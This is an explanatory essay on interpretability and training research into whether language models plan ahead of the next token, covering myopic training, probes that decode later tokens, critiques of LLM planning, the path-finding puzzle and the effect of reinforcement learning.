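A network may hold information that helps with later tokens without having computed it for that purpose. Wu and colleagues use "pre-caching" for computing something because it will help later, even if it is irrelevant to the next token, and "breadcrumbs" for information that helps with the next token and turns out to help later as well.

To separate the two, they trained some networks without the terms where $j > i$, which they call myopic training. A myopic network can still use its earlier activations, but training never adjusts those activations to improve predictions at later positions.

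They first tested this on an artificial task. At each position $n$, the network reads a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$ that is either 0 or 1, and it has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

When the switch is 0, the answer is the number the network has just read. When it is 1, the answer is a sum of sines, one for each of the previous ten numbers. A small network does better if it computes each sine as it reads the number than if it computes all ten when the switch is 1.

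Ordinary training produced this strategy. In one version the switch was on only 1% of the time, so the network would never use about 90% of the sines it computed ($0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$). The ordinary network still reached a loss of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for always answering zero. Probes could also recover the sine of the current number from the ordinary network after its first layer.

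The effect was much smaller on real text. When Wu and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 from scratch, its loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. Since $e^{0.12} \approx 1.13$, the ordinary version gave the correct token about 13% more probability on average. A version that could not use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic version kept about 94% of the benefit of having earlier text. At this size, the features that help with later tokens seem mostly to be ones the model would compute anyway to predict the next token.

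The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size across Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. These experiments probably underestimate how much models prepare for more distant tokens, because the training passages were only 64 tokens long.

A small gap is also compatible with frequent planning, because the gap measures only how much a model gains from preparing for later tokens at the expense of the next one. The "accountant" features in Qwen-3 immediately help the model choose "an", so even a myopic network would benefit from computing them. They could therefore count as breadcrumbs and still meet Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning.

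### Decoding what comes later

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, tried to read later tokens directly from the activations of the open model GPT-J. In their example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They copied one layer's activation at "in" into the end of an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about", and checked whether the model now favoured "New York City".

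The method worked best when the unrelated prompt was replaced with an artificial one trained to bring out the information. It then predicted later tokens with up to 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for guessing each token from the one before it. Accuracy on the token after next was 95% when the model's confidence in its next token was at least 90%, and 26% when that confidence was below 30%. Much of the success may therefore come from predictable phrases.

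In this test, the researchers also supplied the words in between, so "New York", for example, was already in the text when the model had to produce "City". The results show that a single activation carries information that helps with later words, but they don't show that it contains the whole phrase. Pal and colleagues do not call this planning.

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, do use the word. They trained probes on activations from the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict six traits of the coming response:

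- its length in tokens
- the number of reasoning steps
- which animal would appear in a story
- which multiple-choice option the model would pick after reasoning
- whether its answer would be correct
- whether it would take the true side on a factual claim

The probes did better than chance on all six in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also worked, though less accurately, on prompts from datasets not used to train them. In a further test of length and animal choice, larger models within a family gave better results. Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan at least part of a response as soon as they have read the prompt.

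But several of these traits depend heavily on the question. A teacher can look at a maths problem and estimate how many steps a student will need before the student starts planning. It is even harder to call the correctness of an answer a plan, since that would mean the model planned its mistakes. A probe could predict correctness by detecting how hard the question is.

Dong and colleagues report that some traits are easiest to decode from middle or late layers, which they take as a sign that the network computes the traits rather than just carrying them over from the wording. That answers the suspicion that the probes only pick up surface features of the prompt, but not the objection that the model may not use what the probes find. When Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment, changing those activations rarely produced the expected animal, even in Llama 3, the only model in both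 studies.

Dong and colleagues also applied their probes at later points in the response. Accuracy fell in the middle and recovered towards the end, which they interpret as an early outline followed by more local writing. A simpler explanation for the fall could be that they had trained the probes on activations from prompts, not from partly written responses.

More recent studies find that the amount researchers can decode about later tokens falls quickly with distance. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested probes on chains of thought and counted a prediction as correct if the true token was among the probe's top five. Accuracy was above 50% for the next two steps, and stayed high for longer only on tasks with a very regular structure. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), decoding also weakened sharply with distance, but it improved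 as the model wrote more. The paper attributes this improvement partly to the model settling into a plan, but it would also happen if the model's text had become more regular.

### The same computation for easy and hard tokens

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argue in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) that a system taking constant time to produce each token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own".

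One example is a yes-or-no question about whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic. A program can eventually confirm any theorem that follows, but the search can take arbitrarily long, and no program can always recognise a theorem that doesn't follow. A language model asked for a one-word answer doesn't take longer when the theorem is harder, so it can't be running the full search. At least some of its answers must come from a less reliable method.

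This argument holds for problems that need an unlimited number of steps, because the model does a fixed amount of computation before each token. But many problems need only a few steps, which fit in one forward pass, so the model isn't limited to word associations. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin in one pass. It also adds 36 and 59 in one pass.

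For longer problems, a model can write down intermediate results. One with 32 layers that writes 200 tokens of reasoning can compute through up to 6,400 layers in succession. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that step-by-step prompts or training change the nature of the original task. That objection is fair when a user has supplied the method, but it is weaker when the model writes the steps without help, unless the question is only about a single forward pass.

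Their experiments supported their view at the time. Claude 3 Opus solved 59.3% of 600 block-stacking problems without a worked example. When the researchers gave the actions and objects misleading names, it solved none. Misleading names would not have affected a planner that worked from the rules, so the model was probably relying on familiar patterns. But these results are from 2024, before models trained to reason at length were in wide use, so they are weak evidence about current models. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) compares ordinary language models with models that don't have to write from left to right. It notes that newer left-to-right models can reason in writing before they answer, which reduces their disadvantage on tasks that are easier to solve backwards.

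The limit on each pass still matters. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) trained models to pause at selected positions and feed their activations back into the network for several steps before choosing a token. During training, those steps have to predict the next several tokens. These models did substantially better than ordinary ones on mazes, Sudoku and a reasoning test called ProsQA. Ordinary training had evidently failed to teach some useful lookahead. The new models still write one token at a time, so that output format did not cause the ordinary models' weaker results.

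### Training on text that someone else wrote

Bachmann and Nagarajan begin with a more familiar criticism, that small errors build up over a long text. If a model has a probability $\epsilon$ of going wrong at each token, the probability of at least one error in $T$ tokens is

$$1 - (1 - \epsilon)^T$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 200$, this is about 0.87. The calculation assumes that only one text is correct, but most sentences have many acceptable continuations. It also concerns how well a model carries out a plan. A model could have learned a good plan and still make errors while writing it. A system that checks for errors and backtracks could then recover the plan.

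Their own argument is that pretraining can stop a model from learning to plan at all. They tested this with a puzzle about a graph in which several separate paths lead out from a central point. The model gets a shuffled list of the connections and the end point of one path, and has to write that path from the centre outwards. Only the first step is hard, because the model has to work out which path leads to the end point. After that, each point has only one onward connection.

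In ordinary training, the network receives the correct path up to the point it has to predict. It quickly learns to look up the next connection, which is enough for every step except the first. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the network has learned the cheat, it learns nothing more about finding the path from the later steps, and the first step alone provides too little information for it to discover the method.

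The networks fitted all 200,000 training examples perfectly. On new graphs with $d$ paths, they were right about $1/d$ of the time (20% with five paths), the same rate as guessing. When the researchers supplied a wrong first step, the networks nearly always followed the wrong path to its end, so they had learned the cheat.

The same networks solved the puzzle when they had to write the path backwards from the goal, still with a next-token loss. Some also solved easier versions when the researchers hid the correct path during training and made the network predict every step from the graph alone. The failure therefore comes from the loss, the order of the tokens and the help the earlier tokens give, acting together.

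It's hard to say how often ordinary text has this structure, but Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that stories may. A novel may introduce a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution that depends on the backstory, so the novelist has to think of the backstory before writing the conflict. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained on such novels would learn to write plausible resolutions without learning to prepare for them, but acknowledge that this is difficult to test.

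Unlike the puzzle, language offers many partial clues and many small rewards for anticipating a word, as in the choice of "an". *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained only on next-token loss encoded a comparatively large amount of information about later tokens on a task that required it, but mainly encoded the next few tokens on another. So next-token training makes some kinds of lookahead hard to learn but does not prevent lookahead in general.

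Hanna and Ameisen suggest that results vary so much between tasks because backward planning is hard to learn. A model has to learn a different mechanism for each kind of task, and it may do so only after it has exhausted easier ways to reduce its loss. They expect "piecemeal" abilities. For example, a model might plan ahead when choosing an article ("a" or "an") but not when writing a couplet, because articles matter more to its loss.

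### How much the word "plan" claims

A sceptic can accept the evidence that a model planned "rabbit" in advance and still argue that such planning is uncommon and covers only a short span. Results on open models mostly support this, since few of them plan more than a few words ahead. Researchers have traced far fewer cases in large commercial models, so nobody knows how often those models plan or how far ahead.

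The disagreement is also partly about what planning means. Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish knowing about possible actions from assembling them into a sequence that works, even when steps interfere with each other. They argue that people often see the first ability in models and assume the second. For instance, a model's wedding plan can look sensible because nobody will carry it out exactly as written.

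Claude's couplet does not meet this standard. The model represents a word and writes towards it, but the experiments don't show it comparing whole sequences of words or checking that they fit together. Claude could therefore plan its rhymes in Hanna and Ameisen's sense and still be unable to plan in Kambhampati and colleagues' sense. A more cautious description of the couplet result is that the model represents a later word, and this representation affects both that word and some of the words before it.

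*Where's the Plan?* cites evidence from 2024 that a chess-playing network learned to look ahead. Looking ahead is closer to planning in the stricter sense, but results from a network trained on chess positions are weak evidence about models trained on general text.

### What reinforcement learning changes

In pretraining, the model learns from words that other people chose. In reinforcement learning, it learns from its own. The simplest version of the training signal is

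$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[R(y) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the model's complete response, and $R(y)$ is its reward. Every token in the response, including the first, shares the same reward. If one way of starting an answer tends to lead to better endings, training makes that start more likely. In pretraining, by contrast, a later success or failure could not affect an earlier choice of words.

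Reinforcement learning also makes "predict" a less accurate description of what a model does. During pretraining, a probability of 0.44 for "all" is an estimate of how often people's text continues that way. After reinforcement learning, the same number is how likely the model is to write "all", and it need not match how often existing text continues that way.

Downes (2026) repeats an analogy by Garrin McGoldrick. One chess program predicts the move a grandmaster would most likely play. Another has also learned from games it generated by its own exploration, and chooses the move most likely to win. Both output one move at a time, but it would be strange to call the second a next-move predictor.

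The chess analogy describes the aim of training well, but it is less accurate about what the program computes. A program could learn to choose winning moves by recognising patterns, without looking ahead, while one that predicts grandmasters' moves well might have to look ahead because grandmasters do.

Evidence that reinforcement learning makes language models plan more is indirect. Dong and colleagues could decode the length of a response and its number of reasoning steps more accurately in fine-tuned models than in base models, but they did not separate reinforcement learning from other kinds of fine-tuning. Nobody has tested Hanna and Ameisen's suggestion that reinforcement learning adds pressure to plan. It might even reduce the need for internal planning, since a model that reasons in writing can write its plan down. It also would not necessarily solve the path puzzle, because ordinary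 training already gave the network the right first step for every example, and the network still failed to learn how to find it.

To show the difference that later training makes, Piper asked the base version of GPT-2 "who was the president in 1880". It continued the sentence with invented history. She acknowledges that GPT-2 is a weak model, but it is also far smaller than a current chatbot, so the comparison exaggerates her point. A well-trained base model can answer a question if the text is formatted as a question and answer. Her reader's claim that almost all the information in a model comes from pretraining could be true even if later training changes what the model does with that information.

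### Which version survives

"Only predicts the next token" accurately describes the training of a model that has just finished pretraining. It is false of current chatbots, which are trained further, although much of what they know still comes from pretraining. The phrase is true as a description of output, but it doesn't limit how far ahead a model can plan, because the chain rule of probability shows that any distribution over whole texts can be written as a series of next-token predictions.

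The claim about what the network computes doesn't follow from either of these. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) compares that claim to saying that people are only survival-and-reproduction machines. Evolution shaped the brain through survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum is not thinking about either. The post gives the example of Claude predicting line breaks in fixed-width text, which is next-token prediction in the most literal sense. Claude represents its position in the line as a point on a twisted curve in six dimensions and compares that position with the line's width by rotating the curve.

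The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* describes an earlier model that was trained to predict the next character of product reviews and learned to represent whether a review was positive or negative. Both examples are good evidence that a simple objective can produce computations nobody specified. They are weaker evidence for Astral Codex Ten's further claim that nothing at any level supports contrasting human "real thought" with next-token prediction, since a complicated mechanism could still differ from human thought in important ways.

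Even when a network is working only on the next token, it may need several steps, as it did to assemble the acronym "DAG" from separate letters. Networks sometimes work on later tokens too. Changing Claude's "rabbit" features at the line break changed the end of the line and words before it, so the claim that models only predict the next token is false for at least that model and task. Still, each token gets a limited amount of computation, most of the lookahead that researchers have demonstrated covers a few words, and nobody has shown a model working out a whole response before it begins to write.
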